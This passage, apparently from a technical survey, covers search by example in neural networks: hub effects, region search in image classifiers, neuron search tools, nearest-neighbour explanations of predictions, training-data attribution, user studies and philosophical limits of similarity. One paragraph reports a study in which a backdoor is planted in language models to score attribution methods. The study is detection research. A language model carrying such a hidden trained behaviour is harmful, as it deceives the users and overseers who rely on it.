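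Hubs are common in spaces with many dimensions. Nielsen and colleagues illustrate why with 10,000 distances between random points. In 300 dimensions, most of the distances are around 25 and none is below 20, so the points are all almost equally far apart. A little noise can then change which point is nearest. A point slightly closer than usual to the centre of the data will be the nearest neighbour of many others, whether or not it resembles them.

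They found such hubs in five language models. When they compared activations for short passages, the hubs were near neighbours of passages with quite different meanings. When they compared the models' vocabulary token vectors, the hubs were mostly junk, such as long runs of spaces. They recommend correcting for hubs in both kinds of comparison. One of the methods they list, cross-domain similarity local scaling, lowers the score of a candidate with a high average similarity to its own nearest neighbours.

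Some hubs are meaningful, however. A language model predicts the next token by comparing its activation with the vector for every token in the vocabulary, and the hubs in that comparison are common tokens such as "the" and the comma. On one dataset, the Pythia model's top predictions were right 39% of the time when they were hubs and 28% when they were not. An analyst can find the hubs in a corpus by running a few hundred unrelated queries and noting which results recur, then inspect those results before deciding whether to discard them.

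Balasubramanian and Feizi can also filter out results where the matching token is punctuation, a function word such as "of", or a special token, because these tokens cluster tightly and crowd out more informative results. This filter is reasonable for finding topics, but it would hide anything unexpected that the model represents at a comma. They mark the matching token in each passage so the reader knows which word produced the activation.

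The analyst can check how much a list depends on the settings by repeating the search with different settings and counting how many neighbours the two lists share. Schiekiera and colleagues used a similar overlap measure to compare models. On average, 51% of a noun's five nearest neighbours in one model were also among its five nearest when they averaged the similarities from the other seven models. The remaining neighbours could reflect something particular to that model or just noise.

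### Visual Feature Search

In an image, the query can be a region instead of the whole picture. Ulrich and Fong (2022), in *Interactive Visual Feature Search*, built a tool that lets the user highlight an area of any shape and finds the regions of other images with the most similar activations. It works on a layer's feature map, which is a grid of cells with one activation per cell. Suppose the grid is 7 by 7 and each activation has 2,048 numbers:

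1. The tool runs every image in the corpus through the network and saves its feature map.
2. It shrinks the highlighted area to the size of the grid, which gives a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for each cell.
3. It multiplies the query image's map by the mask, crops away the empty cells around the region, and joins the remaining numbers into one vector. A region three cells wide and two cells high gives 3 × 2 × 2,048 = 12,288 numbers.
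4. It slides the same mask over every saved map. A region of this size fits in 5 × 6 = 30 positions, and each position gives another vector of 12,288 numbers.
5. It ranks these vectors by cosine similarity to the query and displays the matching regions.

The tool computes the dot products for all positions at once using a convolution, which graphics processors do very quickly. The mask never changes size, so the search favours regions with the same scale and layout as the query.

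Ulrich and Fong tried the tool on a network that diagnoses diseases from chest X-rays, starting with an X-ray that it had correctly classified as showing an enlarged heart. When they highlighted the heart, the nearest neighbours were the hearts of other patients with the same condition, whereas highlighting a lung returned neighbours with mixed diagnoses. The top results for the two queries looked only slightly different, but the scores for the whole dataset gave clearer evidence. X-rays of enlarged hearts tended to score higher than the rest when the query was the heart, with virtually no difference when it was the lung. This suggests that the prediction is connected with the heart region, but the queries came from only one patient, and the comparison relied on the diagnoses that came with the images.

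Images from wildlife cameras were used to test whether a network's features carry over to new places. Queries showing an animal found similar animals at other camera locations, with scores of about 0.9. Queries showing only background scored above 0.7 only for images from the same location. One query showed a cow that the network had misclassified as a horse, and its nearest neighbours from other locations were horses. This shows that the confusion was already present at the layer searched, though it doesn't explain why the network confused the two.

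The third test used a classifier that often mistook vehicles on snow for snowmobiles or snowploughs. Other researchers had edited its weights so that it would treat snow like asphalt. A search from a snowy road returned other objects on snow and ice before the edit, and asphalt and several cars after it. When Ulrich and Fong highlighted the snow under a scooter, the original network's results included no cars or scooters, while four of the edited network's top five results contained cars.

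In all three tests, they chose queries to examine something they already had in mind. A further test, which came closer to a surprise, used a face as the query in a network trained only on images without people, and the search returned other faces. In a second example, however, several of the matched regions contained no face. They also report that scores were generally higher in a network trained on ordinary photographs. Because the tool doesn't subtract the mean, this may only mean that images are typically more similar to each other in that network.

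Ulrich and Fong emphasise that the tool is qualitative and say that users should confirm what they find with quantitative analysis. The X-ray scores are the closest they come to doing this themselves.

### The cost of a search

Searching a single layer is fast once its activations are stored. Ulrich and Fong searched 50,000 images in an average of 0.26 seconds, using a late layer of ResNet50, a widely used image classifier. The feature maps for about 100,000 images take roughly 9.3 GB. Text needs more space because every token has its own activation. At two bytes per number, Balasubramanian and Feizi's 26 million activations, with 3,584 numbers each, would take about 186 GB. Goodfire's *interpretability infra at frontier scale* describes collecting 3 billion activations overnight from Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with a trillion parameters.

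Preparing for searches that might use any layer and any group of neurons (single units in the network) is much harder. He, Daum and colleagues (2021) calculated that all of ResNet50's activations for 10,000 images take up 1.35 TB. Storing nothing means running all 10,000 images through the network again for every query, which took about two minutes for one of the later layers. Their system, DeepEverest, stores a rough index and recomputes only the activations that might affect the answer.

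To build the index, DeepEverest sorts the images by each neuron's activation and divides them into bins containing equal numbers of images. It stores each image's bin number instead of its activation, and the lowest and highest activation in each bin. With 64 bins, a bin number takes 6 bits and a full activation takes 32, so the index takes a little under 19% of the space needed to store the full activations.

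Suppose the user asks for the image most similar to a query on two neurons, and the query's activation is 5.0 on both. DeepEverest finds the bin that contains 5.0 for each neuron and runs the images in those two bins through the network. Say the first neuron's bin has activations from 4.2 to 5.9, the second neuron's bin has activations from 4.4 to 5.7, and the closest image found is at a distance of 0.5. Any image not yet run is outside both ranges, so it differs from the query by at least 0.8 on the first neuron and 0.6 on the second. Its distance is therefore at least √(0.8² + 0.6²) = 1.0. No remaining image can be closer than the one already found, so the search stops with an exact answer. If the closest image so far had been at 1.3, DeepEverest would have moved on to the next bins.

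With less than 20% of the full storage, DeepEverest answered queries up to 63 times faster than recomputing everything. The gain was largest for small groups of neurons. In a late layer of another image classifier, it had to run 159 of 10,000 images through the network for a query on one neuron, 618 for three neurons and 2,227 for ten. He et al. attribute this increase to distances becoming more alike as dimensions are added, which is also a cause of hubs. A query on a whole layer with thousands of neurons would probably save very little computation, so storing the layer's activations in full makes more sense for that kind of search.

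### Searches that return parts of the model

Visual Feature Search and DeepEverest return inputs. Other tools take an input or a description and return neurons or learned directions. These results show where to look inside the model, but someone still has to work out what each neuron or direction represents.

Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, use a second network to make neurons searchable. For each neuron, they collect the images that activate it most strongly, typically 30, and crop them to the relevant area. They pass the crops through a version of CLIP, a network trained to give images and their captions similar vectors, and average the resulting vectors to get one per neuron. The user's query can be text or an image, because CLIP puts both in the same space. Each neuron's score is its cosine similarity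 to the query minus its similarity to a blank query, which removes the effect of the template or background.

Dreyer and colleagues tested this on a ResNet50 classifier. The query "person" returned neurons that responded to hijabs and to dark skin, and the dark-skin neuron also contributed to the network's recognition of steel drums. They also found neurons for watermarks and for bioluminescence. These searches start from a concept the user can name, so they are closer to testing a labelled list than to exploring from an example. The similarities also come from CLIP, not from the network under study. Dreyer and colleagues point out that a zebra's stripes and a striped fish may be close in CLIP's space even if the classifier uses them very differently.

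Their most relevant result for discovery came from neurons that matched no name in a list of concepts better than they matched a blank label. Three such neurons that mattered for the class "ox" responded to Indian people, palm trees and watermarks, which often appear with oxen in the training images. The researchers had reason to expect watermarks, since they also search for them by name, but the palm trees were less obvious. To test whether such concepts affected the output, they generated images of an Indian person pulling a cart under palm trees, without an ox. The classifier ranked "ox" among its five most likely answers for more than half of these images.

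Neuronpedia, an open-source website created by Johnny Lin, does something similar for language models. Its users can search more than 50 million directions, many of them from sparse autoencoders. One of the two ways to search is through written explanations, which language models produce. One model described a GPT-2 feature as "phrases related to the act of searching", while another described the same feature as instances of the word "search" and its variations.

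The second way is to run a piece of text through the model and see which features respond most strongly. This doesn't depend on the explanations, although users will probably read them to interpret the results. The choice of tokens affects the results, just as the choice of region does in an image. Neuronpedia's documentation gives the example of a sentence about Dickens's novel *Great Expectations*. Ranking the features by their response to the title alone, rather than to the whole sentence, produces a different list, headed by a feature that responds to the word "Great".

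Some features respond to almost any text, so they turn up in almost any search. Lin (2025), in *New Features, Tools, and Our Podcast*, describes a filter that hides features above a chosen frequency, and another that hides the marker at the start of a text, which can produce activations strong enough to obscure all others. Hiding frequent features can also hide general concepts. Lin searched with several words beginning with "z" and had to relax the frequency filter to find a feature for the shared first letter, because such a feature is active more often than one for "zebra". The feature responded to all 427 words beginning with "z" on a Scrabble list. Lin does not report testing words that begin with other letters, which would be needed to show that the feature is specific to "z".

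## Nearest neighbours as explanations of a prediction

An analyst can also use search by example to explain a single prediction. The query is an input that the network has classified, the search corpus is the network's training data, and the user sees the nearest neighbours beside the network's answer. Caruana's group proposed this for pneumonia patients, and most later work applies it to images and text. Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) give an example of such an explanation in *Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations*: this image is a cat because similar images in the training data were also cats.

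That sentence could mean any of three things:

- The training images resemble the new image in representation space. An analyst can check this by comparing activations.
- The training images carry the label that the network has just predicted. An analyst can look this up.
- The training images caused the prediction, so the network would have answered differently without them. To check this, someone has to remove them and train the network again.

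An input's nearest neighbours can share its predicted label without having caused the prediction. Suppose a network learned from 5,000 photographs of cats, and three of them are the nearest neighbours of a new photograph. If the network would have learned the same thing from the other 4,997, removing those three from the training set would not change the prediction.

### Three tests of a similarity measure

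Hanawa and colleagues compared fourteen ways of choosing the most relevant training example on six datasets of images, text and tables. They describe their three tests as minimal requirements.

The model randomization test checks whether a measure's choice of neighbours depends on what the network has learned. For each test input, the measure is used to rank the training examples twice, once with the trained network and once with a copy that has random weights. If the two rankings are strongly correlated, the measure fails.

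The identical class test counts how often the top-ranked training example has the label that the network predicted. For the identical subclass test, each dataset's classes are randomly merged into two groups, A and B, and a network is trained to tell only A from B. The test counts how often the top-ranked example comes from the same original class as the test input. If cats and lorries are both in group A, for example, the best match for a cat should be another cat.

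| Measure | Randomization test | Identical class | Identical subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine, raw inputs | Failed | 0.669 | 0.621 |
| Cosine, last hidden layer | Passed | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| Cosine, all hidden layers | Failed | 0.871 | 0.738 |
| Dot product, last hidden layer | Failed | 0.579 | 0.284 |
| Influence function | Passed | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| Cosine of loss gradients | Passed | 0.996 | 0.753 |

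Raw inputs fail the randomization test automatically, because comparing them doesn't involve the network. Cosine over all layers failed because its rankings with the trained and untrained networks had a correlation above 0.7 on two datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Vehicle (a table of measurements). A measure that ranks examples in a similar order with and without training mostly reflects how similar the inputs are, so its neighbours tell an analyst more about the dataset than about what the network learned. The result depends on the data, since the correlation was close to zero on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Passing the test is also weak evidence, because it shows only that training changed the ranking.

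The subclass test helps assess whether neighbours can reveal concepts that nobody specified. The network's labels did not distinguish cats from lorries, so a search that still matches cats with cats has recovered a category missing from those labels. Cosine similarity at the last layer matched inputs of the same subclass 63.6% of the time, compared with 62.1% for raw inputs. This difference is negligible, because the scores varied by more than 20 points across datasets and runs. Repeating the search on the raw inputs and on an untrained network is therefore a necessary check on any claim that it has revealed a hidden category.

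The best measure compares gradients instead of activations. A network's loss measures how wrong its answer is for a given label. The gradient of the loss lists, for each weight, how the loss would change if that weight increased slightly. Two examples with similar gradients would push the weights in similar directions during training. Hanawa and colleagues use the predicted label for the test input, since the true one is unknown.

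Part of the 0.996 comes from the way this measure uses labels. For logistic regression, a classifier with no hidden layers, they show that the score for a test input **x** and a training example **x′** splits into two factors:

score = cos(**r**, **r′**) × cos(**x**, **x′**)

Here **r** is the list of predicted probabilities minus a list with 1 for the label and 0 elsewhere. Suppose the classes are cat, dog and frog, and the classifier gives a new image the probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). The predicted label is "cat", so **r** = (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1). A training cat with probabilities (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) has **r′** = (−0.2, 0.1, 0.1), and the first factor is 0.98. A training dog with probabilities (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) has **r′** = (0.3, −0.4, 0.1), and the first factor is −0.84, so the dog gets a negative score however much it looks like the new image.

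The first factor is never negative for two examples with the same label, so the measure favours same-class neighbours by design. The first factor alone did no better than chance on the subclass test. The full measure's subclass score of 0.753 is therefore better evidence of useful similarity than its nearly perfect class score.

Hanawa and colleagues included the class tests because users may stop trusting a model if a picture of a dog is given as the explanation for its prediction of "cat". The tests make sense for reassuring users, but someone exploring a network might learn most from the dog picture. A same-class rule would hide any training image from another class that the network represents as similar for a reason unrelated to its label.

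The dot product did badly because it increases with vector length, so a few very long vectors ranked highest for many unrelated test inputs, much like the hubs in ordinary nearest-neighbour searches. Influence functions, which estimate the effect of deleting a training example, had the same problem.

### Neighbours that share the predicted label

Yadav and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method*, used 1,000 test images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10. Layer by layer, they found the nearest training image to each test image by cosine similarity and checked whether the training image's label matched the network's prediction for the test image.

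| Layer | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| First layer tested | 96.2% | 32.8% |
| Last layer | 99.8% | 88.1% |

They chose the last layer for their later experiments because agreement was highest there. That is unsurprising, because the network computes its answer from the last layers, so nearby activations usually lead to the same answer. The 96.2% agreement at the first MNIST layer probably has more to do with the data, since two handwritten sevens look alike before the network has done much processing. Even at the last layer, about one CIFAR-10 image in eight had a nearest neighbour with a different label, so the sentence about cats would be false for those images.

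Agreement on one neighbour also does not show how well that neighbour predicts the network's behaviour on other inputs. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, propose measuring consistency, the probability that two inputs with the same explanation get the same prediction. Suppose 100 test images all have the same training cat as their nearest neighbour, and the network calls 90 of them cats and 10 dogs. Consistency is 0.9 for each of the 90 and 0.1 for each of the 10, so the average is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. A companion measure, sufficiency, considers every input the explanation could apply to, such as all images within a fixed distance of the training cat. Neither measure requires retraining, but both depend on which inputs the analyst tests, so a score from one collection may not hold for another.

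Two images can also get the same label for different reasons. In *Finding Representative Interpretations on Convolutional Neural Networks*, Lam, Chu and colleagues (2021) point out that a network may not use the same decision logic for a similar example as for the query. In the image classifiers they study, the final layers divide representation space into regions with flat boundaries. They search for a region that contains the query and as many other images as possible, with few or no images that the network puts in a different class. All the images in such a region are on the same side of the same boundaries, which is a stronger claim than being close together. Their method needs no concept labels, but it only approximates the best region because a large network has too many boundaries to list.

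### Removing the neighbours

Yadav and Chaudhuri tested whether neighbours caused a prediction by retraining without them. For 500 test images from each dataset, they found each image's nearest neighbours at the last layer, removed those neighbours from the training set, and trained a new network from scratch. A flip means that the new network labelled the test image differently from the original network.

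| Neighbours removed | MNIST: labels flipped | CIFAR-10: labels flipped | CIFAR-10: loss rose or stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 21.2% | 30.2% |
| 5 | 0.6% | 23.2% | 30.6% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 22.8% | 31.2% |
| 15 | 0.6% | 23.4% | 32.8% |
| 20 | 0.8% | 19.5% | 30.3% |

Removing twenty neighbours had no more effect than removing one. Yadav and Chaudhuri suggest that the remaining images contain enough information for the network to learn the same thing.

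The 20% on CIFAR-10 doesn't establish how often neighbours cause predictions, because the study reports no control in which random images were removed or the network was retrained on the full dataset. Two training runs on the same data can produce networks that disagree on some images, because training usually starts from random weights and takes the images in random order. Some of the flips may therefore have come from retraining rather than from losing the neighbours.

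The results suggest that retraining accounts for much of the effect, since the flip rate doesn't grow with the number of images removed and the loss on the test image fell in about 70% of cases. If the neighbours had been supporting the prediction, removing them should usually have raised the loss. A better experiment would also remove equal numbers of random images from the same class for comparison, and repeat each condition with several random starts. *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH* (2026) includes a similar control for image generators, comparing the removal of a coherent group of training images with a random deletion of the same size.

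Influence functions offer a way to estimate the effect of a deletion without retraining. The score for a test input z and a training example z′ is

g(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z′)

where g is the gradient of the loss and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. Multiplying by H⁻¹ turns the training example's gradient into an estimate of how the weights would shift without it, and multiplying by g(z) turns that shift into a change in the loss on the test input. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, checked these estimates by actually removing single training examples from MNIST and retraining. The estimates matched closely, but the model was logistic regression, which is far simpler than a deep network.

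Yadav and Chaudhuri also removed the most influential images instead of the nearest ones, and the predicted labels of 19% to 23% of CIFAR-10 test images flipped, about the same share as when they removed the nearest. This is weak evidence about which method finds the real causes, because to save computation they looked for influential images among only 1,000 candidates and retrained only the last layer.

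With more computing power, researchers can measure the effects of training data by retraining a network many times. *Datamodels* (2022) trains networks on random subsets of the data, then fits a linear function that takes the list of training images in a subset and predicts the output for one test image. The weight on each training image estimates its effect on that output. The training images with large weights mostly look similar to the test image, so resemblance and influence overlap.

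The same work compares these weights with a nearest-neighbour search on satellite images whose coordinates are known. The task is to find training images taken near where a test image was taken. The weights identified more of them than the neighbour search did at every distance tried, even though the task is about resemblance and so ought to suit a neighbour search.

*Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026) gives further reason not to infer causes from resemblance, because it shows that convincingly similar pictures are easy to find without any information about the model. For a generated picture of skateboarding, every method returned skateboarding scenes, including methods that did not use the image generator. The methods that did not use the generator did relatively poorly when the researchers measured the effect of removing the images each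 method had selected.

*Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) uses language models with a planted backdoor, a hidden behaviour that certain training examples teach. Because the researchers know which examples these are, they can score each method on how well it finds them. In one set of results, similarity between activations had an average AUROC of 0.58, against 0.51 for a random ranking, and varied widely between three training runs. Gradient similarity ranged from 0.44 to 0.73, depending on which part of the model's behaviour the researchers took the gradient of. An analyst who asks which examples caused a prediction therefore has to specify which aspect of the prediction to explain.

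*DATE-LM* (2025) plants false facts in training data, such as replacing Italy with Canada, and then tries to trace them. After retraining without the ten examples that an attribution method ranked highest for each fact, the model repeated the falsehood less often than after retraining without those chosen by simpler baselines. Planting false facts avoids some of the difficulty with CIFAR-10, where a model can learn the same thing from any of thousands of ordinary images. *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed* (2023) addresses this redundancy by searching for the smallest set of examples whose removal would flip a prediction. If the set contains hundreds of images, showing a user the nearest three as "the reason" would be misleading.

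### Classifiers that decide by their neighbours

In a nearest-neighbour classifier, the neighbours' labels determine the prediction. *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (2025) notes that a practitioner can then see which training points led to each prediction and inspect them when the prediction is wrong. The explanation is incomplete if a neural network produces the representation space, because all the training data affected which points are close.

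Papernot and McDaniel proposed a way to turn an ordinary trained network into such a classifier, called Deep k-Nearest Neighbors. Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018), in *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors*, applied it to text:

1. Run every training example through the trained network and store its activations at several layers, along with the network's prediction for it.
2. Run a new text through the network and find its 75 nearest neighbours at each of those layers.
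3. Predict the class from the neighbours' labels.
4. Report the share of neighbours in the predicted class, called the conformity score.

With five layers there are 375 neighbours, so if 300 of them are in the predicted class, the conformity is 0.8. High conformity requires agreement in most layers. An input altered to make the network misclassify it would have high conformity only if the alteration also changed its neighbours throughout the network.

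The change had little effect on accuracy. On five text classification tasks and two kinds of network, the results were within 0.4 percentage points of the originals. On a sixth task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy went from 81.2% to 81.0%. The two versions can still give different answers to the same input. If a company continues to use the original network, these neighbours explain the decisions of the changed version rather than the one in use.

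Wallace and colleagues mainly used conformity to find important words, by deleting each word in turn and measuring how far conformity dropped. In film reviews averaging 20 words, this highlighted 3.7 words per review, compared with 5.8 using the drop in the network's ordinary confidence. The difference was clearest with "terribly" in positive phrases such as "terribly charismatic". Across 66 test sentences, the confidence method almost always ranked "terribly" among the most negative words, while conformity ranked it much less negative on average. The conformity method can miss important words in repetitive reviews. If a review praises a film in four ways, deleting one hardly changes the neighbours.

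They also looked for shortcuts in the sentence-pair task. People had written the second sentence of each pair, and earlier studies had found that words like "nobody" and "sleeping" often predicted the answer. The conformity method ranked "nobody" as the most important word every time it appeared in a contradiction. In two other examples, it ranked "wearing" highly when the answer should have depended on the colour of a shirt. Researchers already knew about these shortcuts, so they could check the method against them, but this means the method confirmed known concepts rather than discovering new ones.

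### Do neighbours help people judge predictions?

User studies test whether neighbours are useful to people, and neighbours can be useful without having caused the model's answer. In most of these studies, participants see an input and a model's answer and decide whether the answer is right. They aren't asked to name what the neighbours have in common, so the results provide little evidence about finding new concepts.

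Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested this with 320 members of the public. Participants saw a photograph with an image classifier's label and confidence. Some also saw the three nearest training images, and others saw a heatmap marking important parts of the photograph. The study used ImageNet, which covers a thousand everyday categories, and a harder set of 120 dog breeds. In both, a third of the images had small changes designed to make the classifier fail.

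| Participants saw | ImageNet: accuracy | Dog breeds: accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 72.44% | 61.71% |
| Heatmap (GradCAM) | 72.58% | 60.56% |
| Heatmap (Extremal Perturbation) | 73.85% | 56.67% |
| Three nearest neighbours | 76.08% | 57.20% |

Before each question, every participant had also seen three random training images from the predicted class. Seeing nearer examples therefore improved results on ImageNet beyond what participants gained from learning what the class generally looks like. In a small follow-up with machine-learning researchers, the six who used neighbours also did better, averaging 76.67% compared with 68.00% for the five who used GradCAM.

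The drop on dog breeds came largely from the altered images. On unaltered dog photographs, with each kind of case weighted by its frequency, participants shown neighbours were 82.88% accurate, compared with 81.14% for the classifier alone. On the altered images, the neighbours often showed a breed almost identical to the true one, and participants who weren't dog experts accepted the wrong label.

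The study's design encouraged this mistake because all three neighbours came from the predicted class. If the network classifies a Gordon setter as a mountain dog, the search will always find some mountain dogs that look like it. It will find similar training images with the predicted label for every prediction, right or wrong, and it cannot return a surprising image from another class.

Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *PCNN*, showed people one nearest neighbour from each of the classifier's five most likely classes. In a test on bird species, 27 people saw these neighbours and 33 saw five neighbours from the top class. The classifier had misclassified half of the images in the test pool.

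| | Neighbours from the top class | One neighbour from each of five classes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions accepted | 90.99% | 79.78% |
| Wrong predictions rejected | 22.28% | 49.31% |
| Overall accuracy | 54.55% | 64.58% |

Showing alternatives made people more suspicious, which helped when the classifier was wrong and hurt when it was right, so the overall gain depends on how common errors are. On the full test set, the classifier was right 88.59% of the time. If people behaved the same way at that error rate, those with top-class neighbours would be right about 83% of the time (0.886 × 0.910 + 0.114 × 0.223) and those with neighbours from five classes about 76%. Someone who accepted every answer would do better than either group. Neighbours from several classes therefore make most sense where errors are common, or where missing an error does much more harm than a false alarm.

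Closer neighbours aren't always more useful. In *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (Ford and Keane, 2025), 98 English speakers saw handwritten numerals in Kannada, an Indian script. Half were also shown each numeral's three nearest neighbours. The other half were shown training images that resembled a typical member of the predicted class in the regions most important to the network. These images were further from the numeral being classified than its nearest neighbours were, but closer to the typical class member.

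Participants shown the typical examples judged 70% of predictions correctly, compared with 65% for those shown nearest neighbours, and took about 13 seconds per item instead of 16. They were better at spotting errors and no less confident in correct predictions. Trust in the system did not differ significantly between the groups. The formula that ranks the typical examples uses nothing about the query except its predicted class, so the benefit came from seeing what the class normally looks like rather than from learning which examples the network treats as most similar to the query.

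Explanations by example have also helped people with tasks other than image classification. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes two experiments by Chen and colleagues, one with tabular data and one with text. The experiments compared explanations by example with highlighted input features and with a control in which people had no AI advice. Only the explanations by example improved people's overall performance.

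When a model predicts a number, people may also need help with the differences between a case and its neighbour. *Comparables XAI* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) borrows a method from estate agents, who adjust the price of a similar house for each way it differs from the one for sale. In one example, a similar house sold for $600,000. The system subtracts $76,800 for its larger living area, then adds $2,800 for its poorer condition and $44,800 for its location, using the AI model's predictions at each step. The adjusted price is about $570,700.

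In an experiment, 330 people estimated house prices or salaries. Those who saw these step-by-step adjustments made smaller errors and gave narrower ranges for their estimates than those who saw similar cases alone. The adjustments were possible because the similarity came from recorded attributes such as floor area, not from a network's activations.

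## What a single example can and cannot specify

Activations come with no list of the ways in which they differ. Suppose an analyst searches from a photograph of a retriever on grass, and the ten nearest neighbours are all retrievers on grass. The layer might represent the breed, dogs in general, grass, outdoor scenes, or light fur against a green background. Philosophers call this underdetermination, because all of these concepts fit the query and every neighbour, and the results give no reason to prefer one.

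Neighbours that differ from the query are more informative. If the list also includes a poodle on a sofa, grass can't be what all the photographs have in common. But the analyst can't control whether such a neighbour appears.

### Goodman's objection to similarity

Goodman (1972) argued in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* that calling two things similar is almost uninformative until someone states the respect in which they are similar. In one of his examples, a spectator at an airport may notice the shape and colour of the luggage, while the pilot cares about its weight and the passengers care about its destination and ownership. Which bags are most alike depends on who is comparing them and when.

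Counting the properties that two things share cannot replace choosing a respect in which to compare them, because every pair shares the same number. Goodman shows this by treating a property as the class of things that have it. Four photographs, A, B, C and D, form 2⁴ − 1 = 15 non-empty classes. A class that contains both A and B may include or leave out C, and may include or leave out D, so A and B share 2 × 2 = 4 classes, and so does every other pair. With n things, any two share 2ⁿ⁻² of the 2ⁿ − 1 properties, so by this count two retrievers are no more alike than a retriever and a teapot.

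The result depends on counting every class as a property, including classes that nobody would name. Goodman considers weighting properties by importance instead, but he objects that importance changes with context and interest. That objection is weaker when an analyst studies one layer of one network, because the context stays the same. He also points out that once we say how two things are similar, we no longer need the word "similar". For example, "These photographs are similar in that both show retrievers" means only that both show retrievers.

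Another of his examples, which applies directly to reading neighbour lists, involves three discs. One is half red and half blue, one is half blue and half yellow, and one is half yellow and half red. Any two share a colour, but no colour appears on all three. A neighbour list can also lack a common theme. If the query shows a retriever on grass with a tennis ball, its neighbours might be a retriever on a sofa, a sheep in a field and a ball on a clay court. Each shares something with the query, but an analyst who expects a theme common to the whole list may invent one.

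### Does the network supply the respect?

One could reply that a search by example measures distances between activations, whose positions were set by the network's training, rather than relying on anyone's intuitive sense of similarity. Goodman accepts that statements about motion make sense once there is a frame of reference. "Cosine similarity at layer 32, after subtracting the mean" is just as definite, and two analysts who follow the same procedure with the same corpus will get the same list.

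This removes the ambiguity, but the analyst still has to choose a layer and a measure of similarity, and a different choice of either can put different neighbours at the top. Cosine similarity also gives every direction equal weight, although later layers may depend heavily on some directions and ignore others. Goodman makes a related point about psychologists who map colours or musical pitches by asking people to compare them. He writes that their results "create rather than reflect" a measure of similarity.

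A score also doesn't show which properties produced it. Suppose a layer had one axis for "dog" and another for "grass", so that the query, the retriever on grass, was at (1, 1), a dog indoors at (1, 0) and a sheep on grass at (0, 1). The dog and the sheep would both have a cosine similarity of 0.71 to the query, for different reasons. In a real layer, thousands of directions may contribute to a score.

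The network can supply a similarity relation, but researchers still have to find out which properties the relation depends on. They can add examples that differ from the first, or change the input and measure how far its activation moves.

### What a second example adds

When several concepts fit the same example, it often makes sense to favour the one that covers the fewest items. This is the size principle, which Tenenbaum and Griffiths made central to a Bayesian model of how people generalise from examples. The reasoning is that an example drawn at random from a small class is less of a coincidence than the same example drawn from a large one. If n examples all belong to a concept h that covers |h| items, then

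p(h | examples) ∝ p(h) × (1/|h|)ⁿ

where p(h) is the prior, the probability of h before seeing any examples. A concept that fails to fit even one of the examples gets a probability of zero.

Suppose the corpus contains 100 retrievers, 1,000 dogs (including the retrievers) and 2,000 things on grass, and the analyst initially considers these concepts equally likely. The first example is the retriever on grass and the second is a poodle on grass.

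| Concept | Items | Likelihood, retriever only | Probability | Likelihood, both examples | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrievers | 100 | 1/100 | 0.87 | 0 | 0 |
| Dogs | 1,000 | 1/1,000 | 0.09 | 1/1,000,000 | 0.8 |
| Things on grass | 2,000 | 1/2,000 | 0.04 | 1/4,000,000 | 0.2 |

The poodle rules out the leading hypothesis. It is consistent with both "dogs" and "things on grass", but "dogs" covers half as many items, so each further example of a dog on grass doubles the odds of "dogs" relative to "things on grass". A sheep on grass would have ruled out "dogs" instead. The best second example therefore shares the property of interest with the first and differs from it in as many other ways as possible.

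The calculation assumes that someone drew the examples at random from the concept. If the analyst had instead come across two photographs and then checked which concepts they fit, the size of a concept would not matter. Each of the three concepts would have a probability of one third after the retriever, and "dogs" and "things on grass" would each have a probability of one half after the poodle. Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, found that people followed the size principle more often when the task made random drawing explicit, but not consistently. Different readers may therefore draw different conclusions from the same examples.

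Nearest neighbours are also not random draws from a grouping, so they can make it look narrower than it is. A layer might group all dogs together while placing retrievers closest to other retrievers. If the corpus contains 100 retrievers, the ten nearest neighbours of one could easily all be retrievers, and the size principle would then make "retrievers" look almost certain. To check for this, the analyst could also look at a random sample from the 1,000 nearest items. If most of those are dogs of other breeds, the grouping is broader than retrievers.

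The calculation also cannot suggest a concept that is missing from the table. Suppose someone adds "dogs on grass", with 200 items and the same prior as the others. After the poodle, its probability is 0.95, and "dogs" falls from 0.8 to 0.04. A class containing only these two photographs would have a likelihood of 1/4 and rank even higher, unless its prior were very low. Choosing priors that exclude such classes means deciding which properties are important, as Goodman said. Poth (2022) argues in *Refining the Bayesian Approach to Unifying Generalisation* that the Bayesian account of generalisation complements explanations based on similarity rather than replacing them. Something similar seems true here, since an observant reader can find new concepts in search results, while the size principle can only rank concepts the reader has already thought of.

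### Searching from a small set

An analyst can also search from several examples at once. *Bayesian Sets* (Ghahramani and Heller, 2005) describes a method that takes a few items and ranks the rest of a collection by how well each would fit into the same set. In the paper's illustration, "Bush, Nixon, Reagan" suggests Republican presidents of the United States, whereas "Bush, Putin, Blair" suggests people who were then world leaders, so "Bush" alone would fit either set.

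The score for an item x is

score(x) = p(x | query set) / p(x)

Dividing by p(x) stops items from ranking highly just because they are common. In the version Ghahramani and Heller tested, each item is a list of features marked present or absent, and the score is a product with one factor for each feature.

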